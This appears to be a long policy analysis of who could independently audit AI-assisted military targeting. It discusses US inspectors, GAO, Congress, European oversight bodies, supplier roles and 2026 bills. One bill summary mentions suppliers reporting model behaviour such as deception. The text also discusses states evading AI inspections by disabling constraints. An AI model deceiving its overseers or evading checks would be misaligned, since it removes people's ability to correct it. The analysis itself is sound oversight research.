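The memo is useful evidence because it comes from the command that later struck the school, so it is hard to dismiss as an outsider's complaint. It treats civilian-harm specialists as people who help forces hit the right target. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports a stronger claim from current and former officials, that the programme would almost certainly have reduced the number of noncombatants harmed over the previous year. They may be right, but the programme was new, and nobody has measured its effect on deaths.

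By August 2026 the Pentagon was considering partially restoring these offices. Even at full strength, they could advise commanders but were never independent of them, because they belonged to the organisation whose strikes they studied.

### The inspector general

The Pentagon's inspector general has broader powers. The office can start an investigation by itself, demand documents and publish its findings. In May 2026 it announced an evaluation of how Southern Command, which covers Latin America and the Caribbean, runs its targeting cycle (DoD Inspector General, 2026). The office could therefore examine AI targeting without a new law.

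Under the Inspector General Act, the defence secretary may block an inspector general's audit that requires sensitive operational plans or intelligence if national security makes this necessary. An audit of Maven would require both. If the secretary blocks an audit, the inspector general must inform Congress.

The president can also dismiss the inspector general. President Trump removed the previous one in January 2025. In September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the president had removed several inspectors general, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the notice the law requires, but the judge did not reinstate them. It took nearly a year to appoint a successor at the Pentagon. Just Security reports concerns about the new inspector general's political independence, based on his actions and his earlier ties to the Trump administration.

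The office nevertheless published a report critical of the department. It had begun evaluating the Pentagon's civilian-harm plan on its own initiative at the end of 2024. In its final report of 13 May 2026, the DoD Inspector General (2026) found that the department had not fully met any of the plan's 11 objectives by its deadline, although it had mostly met seven by February 2025. The department then stopped funding a database for tracking civilian harm and lost many of its specialists. The report concluded that the Pentagon might not be complying with a policy that federal law requires it to have.

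Critics disagreed about how independent this was. The civilian-protection center's former chief of harm assessments told The Intercept (2026) that the report was a "whitewash" that played down the damage. But an office under complete political control would be unlikely to publish a finding that its department might be breaking the law. Members of Congress also used the report. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* quotes the senior Democrat on the House armed services committee telling the Army's leader, "You are in violation of the law right now".

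The Pentagon's under secretary for policy did not accept that the department needed a plan to ensure it complied with the law, and none of the inspector general's recommendations had been resolved when the report was published. The inspector general can keep asking for an answer but cannot order the department to change.

The evaluation also took more than 16 months, long enough for five of Maven's 90-day development cycles. Regular reporting might help. On 12 May 2026, more than ten weeks after the Iran war began, the inspector general became its lead overseer, with a duty to report to Congress every quarter. The first report, the DoD Inspector General's *Operation Epic Fury* (2026), describes the campaign and the oversight work that the inspectors general of several departments have planned or completed. A quarterly report could include approval rates and results from seeded-error exercises,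 if the office had staff who could run the exercises.

### The Government Accountability Office and Congress

GAO is better protected from the Pentagon than any of the oversight bodies inside it. The president cannot dismiss GAO's head, who serves a single 15-year term. But GAO depends on Congress for its budget, which House appropriators proposed cutting by about half in 2025. Congress did not adopt the cut.

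GAO's review of the test office took six months. Its auditors obtained staffing data, interviewed officials throughout the office and published criticisms that staff might have hesitated to make publicly. A similar team could interview analysts about rejected nominations.

GAO spends most of its time on work that Congress requests or requires, so a committee could direct it to Maven or keep it busy elsewhere. It has a broad legal right to government records and can sue for them, but not when they concern activities that the president has designated as foreign intelligence. Intelligence staff do most targeting work, so this exception could leave GAO with the software's contract and test results but without the evidence behind a target nomination.

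Agencies must tell Congress what they are doing about GAO's recommendations, but they don't have to adopt them. In December 2025 GAO made 13 recommendations on the Pentagon's testing policies. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, according to GAO. Eight months later, Warren and Norcross wrote that the department had not addressed any of them.

Congressional committees are best able to make the Pentagon respond, because they control its budget and the Senate confirms its leaders. In an example CNAS gives from the drone programme, the executive branch refused for some time to show Congress the legal basis for killing Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen, in Yemen in 2011. The White House gave way when it feared that senators would delay the confirmation of a new CIA director.

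That kind of pressure works for one document in a prominent case, but committees are badly placed to examine 1,000 nominations. CNAS found that the committees competed for information about drone strikes and lobbied the executive branch to keep it from one another. Each agency was eager to inform its main oversight committee but avoided cooperating with the others. Secrecy rules also divided the material, so no member or committee could see every strike in every theatre. Maven draws on both military and intelligence data, so oversight of it would probably be divided in the same way.

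CNAS also describes how overseers who work behind closed doors can come to admire the agency they are supposed to check, and gradually become loyal to it. Officials showed committees striking accounts of individual operations, and members asked about particular targets more often than about whether the programme worked. An account of a successful AI-assisted strike could have the same effect, since it leaves out the nominations that were wrong.

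Individual members of Congress have less power than committees. Warren and Norcross asked Hegseth 26 questions about the test office and gave him two weeks to answer, but members of the minority party cannot normally issue subpoenas by themselves. Even a law may not be enough. After Hegseth's order, Congress required him to request enough money for the test office to do its statutory job, but Warren and Norcross say GAO's audit shows he has not done so.

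No American body therefore qualifies as an independent auditor of AI targeting. GAO is the best protected against dismissal, while the inspector general is better placed to examine operations. A joint audit could combine these strengths, but Congress would still have to pay for specialists, close the gap in GAO's access to intelligence, and limit the defence secretary's power to stop the audit.

### Germany and the Netherlands

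Other democracies give overseers regular access to secret work. Germany's parliament elects some of its own members to a Parliamentary Control Panel, which oversees the three federal intelligence services, including the armed forces' own. The government must inform the panel about the services' general activities and about particularly important events. Panel members can also demand files, question staff and enter the services' premises, and a full-time representative with a staff investigates for them. Having one panel avoids some of the rivalry that CNAS found in Washington.

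The panel is weaker on publication. It meets in secret and can issue a public assessment of a particular matter only if two-thirds of the members present agree, so the governing parties can usually block one. The government may withhold information for reasons such as protecting a source, although it must explain why. Appointment is also political, because candidates need the votes of a majority of the whole parliament, which in 2025 rejected those from two opposition parties, the AfD and the Left.

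Germany's panel covers the intelligence services, but not the army's use of targeting software. A separate parliamentary commissioner for the armed forces can visit any unit without warning and publishes an annual report, but mainly protects soldiers' rights. To audit targeting software independently, Germany would need to combine the panel's access to secrets with the commissioner's access to military units, and add engineers.

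The Dutch review committee for the intelligence services (CTIVD) is more like an auditor. Its members are not serving politicians, and they can look directly into the services' computer systems. They choose their own investigations and publish reports, putting secret details in a classified annex. The committee judges whether the services act lawfully, not how often they are wrong, and it would have no authority to track what happens to a target nomination once it reaches an operations room. But in 2016 it did publish a review of how Dutch military intelligence contributed to targeting.

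### Whether a supplier can act as a check

Suppliers know more about their models' weaknesses than most government overseers do. In 2026, one supplier, Anthropic, sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. Just Security reports that the Pentagon rejected the company's proposed safeguards and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of military work. The Pentagon then signed a contract with OpenAI.

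Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons, and that AI made surveillance possible on a dangerous new scale. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model for any lawful purpose, and held that the government, not a contractor, should decide what the armed forces may do.

A company does not have to sell its product for a use it considers unsafe. But if a country's limits on autonomous weapons depend on which supplier wins a contract, those limits can disappear when the contract ends, and a less careful supplier might never ask for any.

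The courts reached different results under different laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

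The appeals court's reasoning counts against letting suppliers control how the military uses their models. It applies less well to auditors, who would need to read a model's outputs and logs but not change the model. That access would still create a risk of leaks.

Anthropic's proposed terms also covered different ground from an audit. They ruled out certain uses, but they did not set an acceptable error rate or say how carefully people had to check the results. They also did not prohibit software that recommends targets to officers. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) says that Central Command used Claude through Maven in the war on Iran. If Claude had misreported an intercept and an officer had approved the target after 20 seconds, neither of Anthropic's two limits would have applied.

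A supplier may not know how the military has used its product, but an auditor with access to the logs could find out. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

A supplier is also a poor judge of its own product because it has a commercial reason to blame operators or bad data when something goes wrong. The military chooses and pays the supplier, so a supplier that objects can lose the contract and whatever influence it had. Anthropic's refusal did not stop the Pentagon from using language models for targeting, since other companies' models were available.

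Suppliers would be more useful as witnesses than as auditors. The Pentagon could require them by contract to give auditors their test results, lists of known faults and records of every update. The contracts should also require suppliers to preserve old models after the military stops using them. The Pentagon had dropped Claude by early October, so anyone who wanted to rerun Claude's work from the first day of the war would need the version Maven used in February.

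## Proposed audit bodies and laws

Several proposals from 2026 would create a new body to oversee AI targeting or expand the duties of an existing one. Küsters and Conradie propose the most complete European plan. Members of the US Congress introduced at least seven bills on military AI that year, and parts of some went into versions of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly defence policy law.

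The proposals differ most in who would examine targeting, but also in which systems would be covered, what the examiners could see or order, and what would follow a bad finding. Küsters and Conradie would send reports of a military's errors to a body outside that military, whereas the American bills would mostly require the Pentagon to check itself and inform Congress.

### Error reports on the aviation model

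Küsters and Conradie want EU countries to report targeting errors caused wholly or partly by an AI system's output. A body with security clearances would run the scheme, either under the European Defence Agency, which helps EU governments develop military equipment together, or as a new EU institution. Countries would also contribute to a shared, anonymised database of these failures and, where possible, supply records of the data that trained each system. Parliamentary oversight bodies could read the database, and independent researchers could read a redacted version.

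The model is Regulation 376/2014, the EU law on reporting safety incidents in civil aviation. Pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics must report listed kinds of incident, including near misses, within 72 hours. Their employers analyse what happened and pass the reports to a national authority, which adds them to a European database. Employers may not punish staff for honest mistakes they report, but this protection excludes wilful misconduct and serious disregard of an obvious risk.

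Küsters and Conradie do not mention that protection, but a military scheme would need something like it. In the coast road example, the analyst who discovers that yesterday's fuel truck was a water tanker is the best person to report the error, but commanders might blame her for it. Protecting her is harder than protecting a pilot, because a wrong strike can be a war crime and prosecutors may need the same evidence.

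If a country has to report only errors that result from an AI output, someone must decide what caused an error before reporting it. After a strike like the one in Minab, a European force could blame the outdated database and report nothing. It would be safer to require a report of every wrong identification in which AI handled the target at any stage, and to let the outside body work out the cause.

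Even if units reported honestly, a reporting scheme would count only the errors that people discovered. Suppose one unit makes 40 errors and finds half of them, while another makes 100 and finds a tenth. The first reports 20 errors and the second reports 10, so the unit that made more errors appears to have made fewer. Reports are useful for learning how errors happen, but estimating how often they happen requires a random sample of past decisions.

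A body under the European Defence Agency would be outside each country's chain of command. But the agency answers to EU governments, and their defence ministers sit on its steering board, so ministers whose forces made the errors could influence its budget and priorities. The plan also gives the body no stated right to enter a targeting cell, copy its logs or choose its own cases, and it sets no penalty for a country that fails to report.

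### A minimum time for review

The same plan includes binding rules on how people use targeting software. Nobody could act on an AI recommendation until a minimum review period had passed. Operators would train to resist automation bias, and the software would have to show them confidence scores and its reasoning. The rules would cover advisory software if its design, speed or opacity makes real human review unlikely. They could also ban systems whose actions nobody can reconstruct, and make tamper-proof logs a condition of lawful use.

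Just Security finds that the bills American legislators have proposed do not deal with the consequences of the pace and scale of AI-enabled operations.

Küsters and Conradie do not say how long the minimum should be, and its effect would depend on whether it applied to waiting time or review time. The Army's goal is 1,000 decisions an hour, with 20 people making them. If the rule only delayed action on each recommendation by ten minutes, about 167 would be waiting at any moment, but reviewers would still have just 72 seconds for each. If the rule required a reviewer to spend ten minutes on each recommendation, the same 20 people could decide on no more than 120 targets an hour. A commander would have to choose between more staff and fewer targets only under the second rule.

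More time does not help without better evidence, so a minimum review period would have to come with a minimum set of evidence, such as a recent image and one source that did not depend on the software.

Küsters and Conradie argue that urgency did not prevent review in Minab or in the Gaza cases they describe. Even so, any workable rule needs an exception for urgent threats such as mobile launchers, and commanders would be tempted to use it often. If the log recorded each use and the reason for it, auditors could at least see whether a unit treated half its targets as emergencies.

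EU law may not allow the binding parts of this plan. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states and exclude legislative acts from foreign and security policy. Küsters and Conradie acknowledge that a separate regulation would need its own basis in the treaties, but they do not identify one. Their other suggestion, to reopen the AI Act's military exclusion, would face similar resistance. It would be easier for any country to write review times, logging and auditors' access into its procurement contracts and penalise suppliers that broke the terms.

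### A parliamentary committee with engineers

Küsters and Conradie would also strengthen the European Parliament's security and defence subcommittee (SEDE), which became a full committee in 2025. SEDE would gain technical staff and a dedicated role in overseeing AI in armed conflict. Defence ministries would give it classified briefings, on the model of Germany's Parliamentary Control Panel. It could use these briefings to publish a yearly assessment of how well member states kept meaningful human control.

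This part of the plan comes closest to an independent auditor, since members of the European Parliament command no troops and owe their seats to voters, not defence ministers. But ministries would take part voluntarily, so one with embarrassing results could refuse access, and the yearly assessment would then cover the countries with the least to hide. The committee could reduce this problem by publicly naming the countries that refused.

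### An inspector like the atomic energy agency

Küsters and Conradie raise the possibility of a body for military AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks whether countries divert nuclear material from civilian uses to weapons. States would build into their systems a standard layer of constraints on what the software may do, and inspectors would check that the layer was present and intact. Küsters and Conradie call this the most speculative of the four ways they consider for states to prove they are keeping their commitments.

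Military AI is harder to inspect than nuclear weapons. Inspectors can count missiles and measure radioactive material, but two AI systems with identical chips and code can behave quite differently if they were trained differently. A state could also switch off a system's constraints after the inspectors left. Secure hardware that records what a chip runs might help, but it is still a research idea, and no international body yet has the expertise to do the inspections.

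An inspection is informative only if cheats often fail it. Suppose half of all states comply with a treaty, and 95 per cent of those pass inspection. If 90 per cent of the cheats also pass, a pass raises the probability that a state is complying only from 50 to 51 per cent. If inspectors catch 80 per cent of the cheats, a pass raises it to 83 per cent, so detection doesn't have to be perfect. Game theorists use the term "pooling equilibrium" for the bad case, in which honest and dishonest parties look alike and nobody learns anything from the result.

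Even a successful inspector of this kind would check less than an auditor would. It could confirm that a program does not select targets without a person's approval, but not whether that person had 20 seconds or an hour to decide.

The other three ideas are more modest. Developers could publish the results of standard tests of how their models behave in a crisis, though a state could stage the tests. States could monitor the advanced chips used to train the largest models, which are easier to inspect than software, but this would reveal little about small image-recognition models that run on ordinary hardware. States could also report AI targeting errors to one another and work together to find the causes. The precedent is a 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other of dangerous encounters at sea. Küsters and Conradie concede that states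 have strong reasons to hide such failures, and no world authority could force them to report.

Diplomatic talks have not got as far as these proposals. The UN expert group on autonomous weapons has repeatedly stalled over how to define autonomy. Küsters and Conradie want the EU's diplomatic service to make a narrower proposal there, covering disclosure and incident reports, and to support talks in another forum if the group remains blocked. States also held UN talks on military AI in June 2026, for which Human Rights Watch wrote its briefing. A separate series of summits on responsible military AI, known as REAIM, began in The Hague in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024. Both summits produced non-binding political statements that set up no inspector.

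### A pause after grave civilian harm

*America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (Hudson, 2026) argues that Congress should make three steps automatic when there is credible evidence of grave civilian harm. The military would temporarily suspend the system from comparable missions, an independent reviewer would examine the data and the approval process, and the public would get an explanation of the system's part in the strike.

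Hudson borrows the idea of an "error budget" from software engineering, where a team may set an agreed level of failure for a service. When failures exceed that level, the team stops releasing new versions until it has found and fixed the problem, but the service keeps running. A strict military equivalent would freeze updates to Maven and its spread to new units. Hudson's rule would go further by suspending Maven itself for some missions.

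Hudson's rule also differs from an error budget in that a single event triggers it, rather than a rate. Suppose one AI-assisted strike in 10,000 caused grave civilian harm. In a campaign of 13,500 strikes, Hudson's figure for Iran, the chance of at least one such event would be 74 per cent. A large campaign would therefore probably trigger the rule even if its error rate were very low. Supporters could fairly answer that 123 dead children warrant a pause whatever the error rate. But commanders would need to know in advance how long a pause could last and which missions counted as comparable, and Hudson specifies neither.

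Under this rule, the pause after the Minab school strike could have started in the first days of the war, because the military reportedly had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school. An independent reviewer might have found the outdated database entry within days, in time to check thousands of other targets. Suspending only Maven, however, might not have addressed the cause, because staff could have gone back to the same database with slower tools. The pause would have worked better if it had covered old intelligence on fixed sites, whichever program displayed it.

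The proposal does not specify an auditor. If the defence secretary appointed one after each incident, the auditor would depend on the person with the most to lose from the findings. A standing body would avoid this dependence and save the weeks needed to hire staff and obtain clearances.

### The Senate bills

Congress had considered wider oversight before the war. The AWARE Act, proposed in 2024, would have covered AI targeting and decision-support systems as well as weapons, according to Senator Welch's office in *The Artificial Intelligence Weapons Accountability and Risk Evaluation (AWARE) Act* (2024). The 2026 bills differ on whether they cover such systems, which matters because Maven provides advice and people make the decisions.

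Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* covers decision support most clearly. It classifies "intelligence fusion or target recommendation for lethal operations" as a high-consequence use of AI. Before forces could use such a system, an under secretary of defence or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff would have to confirm in writing that it had passed realistic tests and a legal review. The system would also need logs good enough for investigators to use, a list of known failures, continuous monitoring and clear procedures for overriding it.

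The bill also requires, among other things, that the accountable officer have the "authority and practical ability" to stop the system and a procedure for passing doubtful outputs to someone else. These provisions would give the officer a real means of refusing a target, but others are weaker. The officer would get the information needed to understand a recommendation only "to the extent technically feasible", so a supplier could meet the requirement with a system that nobody can explain.

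Congress would hear about a new category of high-consequence system 15 days before its first use, or up to 48 hours afterwards in extraordinary circumstances. A replacement model, such as Claude's successor in Maven, might not count as a new category. Gillibrand's bill would go further on autonomous weapons. According to her office's *Section-by-Section Analysis* (2026), it would ban most of them, and the Pentagon could field the rest only with a congressional resolution of approval, which would last three years. This would give a body outside the Pentagon a veto over those weapons, but not over software that recommends targets.

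Gillibrand's bill would also require incident reports, but for different incidents from those in the European plan. Suppliers of the most advanced models would have 72 hours to report stolen models or corrupted training data, and seven days to report newly found weaknesses or worrying behaviour, such as deception. The Pentagon would then have a week to tell Congress. The list of incidents does not include wrong targets, so if a model misread an intercept and people died, the supplier might not have to report the error, and might never learn of it.

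The broad definition in Senator Adam Schiff's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* covers weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets", but the bill's main requirements do not apply to systems that are not weapons or whose only purpose is identifying potential targets. Maven helps people order strikes but fires nothing itself, so Pentagon lawyers could argue that it is not a weapon system. The bill's senior review would also not apply to weapons that attack only targets selected by a person.

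Schiff's bill would allow, but not require, an audit of how people use these systems. Testing "may include" whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation. Changing "may" to "shall" would make those tests mandatory. The bill is stronger on reporting after operations. Twice a year, the Pentagon would have to send Congress reports on significant uses of AI, with an assessment of how well human oversight worked and an account of incidents that killed or injured civilians. Just Security notes that few of the bills specifically require monitoring or reporting of civilian harm, or of failures in how people and machines work together.

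A designated commander would be responsible for each engagement or class of engagements. Schiff's bill defines this commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the system. Read literally, this could make one senior officer accountable for every target struck on the first day in Iran. Even working 24 hours without a break, that officer would have had about 86 seconds for each of 1,000 targets. Naming a commander gives investigators a starting point, but other people would have to check the targets.

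Within about a year of the bill becoming law, the defence secretary would have to review the covered systems already in use and stop using any that he could not certify as compliant. The bill also calls for a justification for continuing to use such systems while the department fixes them, which is hard to reconcile with an immediate stop. It assigns no outside auditor to check the secretary's certifications, so he could certify a system because he wanted to keep it.

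Staff could challenge him under the bill's whistleblower protections, which include anonymous complaints. The exception to confidentiality is also awkwardly drafted. It covers "significant misconduct, including violations of law", presumably to stop wrongdoers from hiding, but an analyst with evidence of an unlawful strike might read it as a warning that her own name could be disclosed.

The other bills are narrower or less specific about decision support:

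- Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed focus on autonomous weapons in their *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, but would also have the Pentagon sort AI capabilities by how much human judgment they need. Axios' *Dems introduce bill for "responsible" defense AI* (2026) reports that it would require human oversight and a manual override until systems reached a reliability threshold.
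- Senator Mark Kelly's bill would require the Pentagon to keep records of targeting decisions, train people in working with machines and maintain a civilian-harm office in its policy department.
- Kelly and Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, would have the Pentagon study when AI improves or weakens people's performance, and in which jobs this matters most. Just Security considers this the strongest bill on operators' competence.
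- Slotkin's bill, which MeriTalk dates to March, mainly prohibits certain uses of AI. Its comparison with human error rates applies only to autonomous weapons under a waiver.

According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs made a bipartisan proposal in July to require commanders, for five years, to verify AI-generated targets using a source other than AI. This resembles the Israeli army's old requirement for human-derived intelligence. A second source is a good safeguard against a faulty image label, but it might have failed in Minab, where the outdated military database was a source other than AI. The rule would also need to require that the evidence be recent.

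| Bill | Software that only recommends targets | Failures in how people use it | Who would do the checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gillibrand | Covered | Training and override rules; no required test of reviewers | Senior Pentagon officials, with notice to Congress |
| Schiff | Partly covered, with large exceptions | Optional tests; required reports on human oversight | Pentagon officials and its test office, with reports to Congress |
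| Coons–Reed | Partly covered; focuses on autonomous weapons | Human oversight and manual override | The Pentagon |
| Kelly | Records of targeting decisions | Training in working with machines | The Pentagon |
| Kelly–Cotton | Studies AI's effects on personnel | The main subject, but as a study | The Pentagon |
| Slotkin | Not covered by the error-rate test | Human error rate as a benchmark for waivers | The defence secretary |
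| Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs | AI-generated targets covered | A second source, for five years | Commanders |

The last column lists no outside auditor. Congress is outside the Pentagon, but under these bills it would mostly read the Pentagon's reports on its own work. Schiff's bill explicitly provides for internal auditors, requiring that cleared personnel "of the Department" be able to audit the technology and its data. According to Just Security, provisions that call for testing throughout a system's life do not necessarily specify who should run the tests, what they should test or what result would be good enough.

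If the Pentagon had to record target data, the software's reasoning and each operator's actions, those records could make an outside audit possible later. Congress could give the Government Accountability Office or the inspector general the right to read them and to run exercises with deliberately planted errors.

### The 2027 defence bill

Bills on military AI rarely pass on their own, so their sponsors try to add them to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA). The 2026 act increased Congress's oversight of autonomous weapons and gave it more insight into the Pentagon's legal reasoning, according to Lawfare, a legal-affairs publication. It also set up a framework for assessing AI models, according to LawAI, a legal research institute.

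The Senate armed services committee approved its version of the 2027 defense bill on 10 June 2026. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the AI provisions largely followed the Coons–Reed bill and included substantial parts of Kelly's, and that the Republican majority accepted them. The committee also included the Kelly–Cotton study. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure 'ultimate human responsibility'* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's contribution as a way to keep people in authority over lethal force. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI.

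Section 1647 of the Senate version covered autonomous weapons and AI used in targeting. Operators would have to be able to supervise and stop the use of force, and would train to question and override the software. The Pentagon would sort systems into two risk tiers, each with its own level of human judgment, and keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. Section 1653 called for rules to keep a clear human chain of command. The Senate version also banned lethal autonomous weapons without appropriate human judgment and dropped the waiver in Slotkin's bill.

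An incident repository would record system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses could be the most valuable entries, because if the Pentagon counted every wrong target nomination that a reviewer caught, the repository would show where human review was working. A repository limited to malfunctions might omit such cases, including a misidentified tanker that an analyst rejected.

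The operational test office would have to make sure that covered systems worked in realistic conditions against enemies who adapt. This job suits the office, but Liang reports that the Pentagon had asked to cut the office's budget by two-thirds that same year. Without the staff for these new duties, the office would certify systems after little testing.

The House version would leave more to the Pentagon. Section 1502 would create a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Section 1524 would extend Directive 3000.09 to AI that supports or materially influences decisions about force. The new policy would have to cover audit trails, testing, training and human intervention, but the Pentagon would write the details. President Trump had already ordered the Pentagon on 5 June to rewrite the directive, so the House provision would shape that revision.

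In July, Just Security expected both chambers to pass their versions within a week, but the Senate took longer. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke's (2026) *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* still compared the full House's bill with the Senate committee's. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, published *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, which urged legislators to put strong safeguards in the final bill.

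The House armed services committee released that bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, on 8 December (Smith, 2026, *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA*). It had no bill number that day, and both chambers still had to pass it before the president could sign it into law. The section numbers and wording above come from the earlier House and Senate versions, which negotiators could change or drop, so they do not show what the final bill requires of targeting software.

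Some of the final bill's testing provisions bear on oversight. Section 212 covers the deputy directors of the operational test office and the availability of annual reports the office had taken offline. Section 217 covers regional test centres and a repository for test data, and section 218 covers an alternative way of testing some programmes. Section 234 would set up a pilot programme on automated tools to protect the data AI systems use. Better data security could make it harder for an enemy to corrupt a targeting model, but it would not measure how often officers approve the wrong target.

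## The argument for outside audit and the objections to it

Most of the plans and bills of 2026 would leave the checking of AI targeting to the armed forces. The case for giving the job to outsiders rests on four premises:

1. Human approval does not reliably catch the errors of targeting software.
2. The people who run these systems have reasons not to look for those errors, or not to report them.
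3. Outsiders can get enough access to find the errors without endangering operations.
4. Outside audit would prevent more harm than it causes.

The argument depends on all four premises. For example, auditors would have little to find if officers caught nearly every error themselves, and internal auditors would be enough if armed forces reported their errors candidly.

The first premise has the best support, and the other three are easier to dispute. In experiments, people followed wrong advice they could have checked, and an Israeli officer described approving targets in 20 seconds. Nobody has published how often working targeting staff catch errors, so it is unclear how far their approval falls short as a check.

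### Whether armed forces would find their own errors

In January 2026 Hegseth sent senior leaders an AI strategy for the Pentagon, which he calls the Department of War (2026). He wrote that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He listed testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and ordered a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Leaders of the main AI projects must report how quickly they deploy software. A system's future funding depends mainly on how much people use it and how it affects missions.

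Inkstick, a foreign-policy magazine, says this measures success by adoption instead of reliability. That is a little unfair, since an unreliable system could score badly on its effect on missions. But Hegseth asks for no error rate in his unclassified memo, and he mentions civilians there only as department employees. A project leader who spent a month looking for false nominations would fall behind on deployment speed and might gain nothing for it.

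The Pentagon could easily class an audit body as a barrier. According to Air University, the US Air Force's teaching institution, Hegseth said that barriers in areas such as testing were "now treated as operational risks". His board can waive only non-statutory requirements, so auditors' right of access would be safer if it were written into law. Even that might not be enough, because the Pentagon has made deep cuts to a civilian-harm centre that the law requires it to run.

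The law also gives armed forces little reason to look for honest mistakes. Crootof (2026) explains in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* that nobody is criminally liable for a wartime act unless someone committed it wilfully, and that a state is responsible only if it broke international law. Civilians harmed by accident have no legal remedy, and military contractors are exempt from product liability. The people who built and used software that contributed to an accidental killing may therefore pay nothing. Crootof wants a scheme to compensate victims, partly because it would give institutions a reason to prevent future accidents.

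Küsters and Conradie suspect a worse motive. They argue that poorly regulated AI can serve as a "responsibility sink" that absorbs the blame for wrongful strikes, and that this suits both the officials who order strikes and the companies that sell the software. Their paper offers little direct evidence of anyone's motives, but the argument for audit does not depend on bad faith, because ordinary career incentives would be enough to support it.

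Armed forces also have good reasons to find their errors. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that attributed half of the civilian harm incidents in Afghanistan to misidentification. Each of those strikes used up a weapon and left the real target unharmed. The same experts found that special operations missions succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. Better intelligence could have caused both changes, so this does not prove that sparing civilians helps win battles, but it is evidence against a conflict between the two aims. The Pentagon hired about 166 people to reduce civilian harm after 2022, partly to make its forces more effective. New leaders then dismantled most of the programme, so the Pentagon's interest in its own mistakes depended on who was running it.

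Some errors are also much easier to notice than others. Soldiers learn at once that the software missed a tank if the tank opens fire. But if the software mislabels a farmer's truck as a launcher and the military destroys it, the strike may be recorded as a success. Even a well-meaning military will therefore probably learn less from mistaken strikes on civilians than from missed targets.

A fairly simple study could test the second premise. An internal team and an outside team would each examine the same random sample of strikes without seeing the other's results. If they found about the same errors, an outside audit would add little to that force's own reviews. The nearest existing comparison is between Africa Command's count of civilian deaths in Somalia and the much higher count by Airwars, but the two organisations used different evidence and standards of proof.

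### Secrecy and the precedents for outside access

Viveros Álvarez (2024), in *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support*, complains that armed forces often withhold details of their systems, including the training data, on grounds of national security. In her view this makes attempts at oversight futile.

Some of the secrecy is justified. A report naming the type of netting that prevents a model from detecting launchers would help an enemy hide them, though a report that analysts caught 40 per cent of the errors planted to test them would help much less. Auditors could publish the second kind of finding and give the first only to people with security clearances. They would still need to see both, and several kinds of outsider have already had this sort of access.

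**Intelligence oversight.** Committees of the US Congress have examined secret intelligence work since the 1970s. In one investigation, Senate intelligence committee staff read more than six million pages of CIA records on the detention and interrogation of prisoners, working in a building and on a computer network that the CIA provided. In 2014 the agency's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly accessed the Senate staff's part of the network, and the CIA's director apologised. The public received a redacted summary of about 500 pages, while the full report, more than ten times as long, stayed classified.

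That investigation is good evidence that outsiders can handle very sensitive files. It also suggests that auditors need their own computers. But the Senate staff took about five years to study a programme that had already ended. Maven's developers worked in 90-day cycles, so an audit that took five years would describe software that nobody used any more.

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is a closer model for an audit body. Congress created it in 1988 to oversee safety at the plants that make and maintain American nuclear weapons. It keeps inspectors at major sites and is legally entitled to information about the weapons themselves when its work requires it. It cannot give orders, but it publishes recommendations that the energy secretary must accept or reject in writing. A 2018 Energy Department order narrowed the board's access, and Congress responded by strengthening the board's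 rights.

The board, however, inspects plants and has no say over how anyone uses the weapons. A plutonium plant also stays in one place, and a leak would harm American workers and their neighbours, who can complain to their representatives. The people at risk from a mistaken target nomination usually live in another country and may be on the enemy's side, so an audit body for targeting would have fewer defenders in Congress when others tried to restrict its access.

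**Accident investigation.** The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates the causes of crashes and leaves legal blame to others. It led the investigation of the January 2025 collision between an Army helicopter and an airliner near Washington, which killed 67 people. That case shows that civilian investigators can examine a military crew's decisions and equipment. But they could recover the wreckage and flight recorders, while the physical evidence of a strike is usually in enemy territory. Pilots also risk their own lives when they make mistakes, whereas a targeting officer may be hundreds of miles from the strike. And crash investigators start with a known accident, but auditors of targeting would also have to find errors that nobody had noticed.

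METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the newest precedent, a pilot in which the AI companies Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

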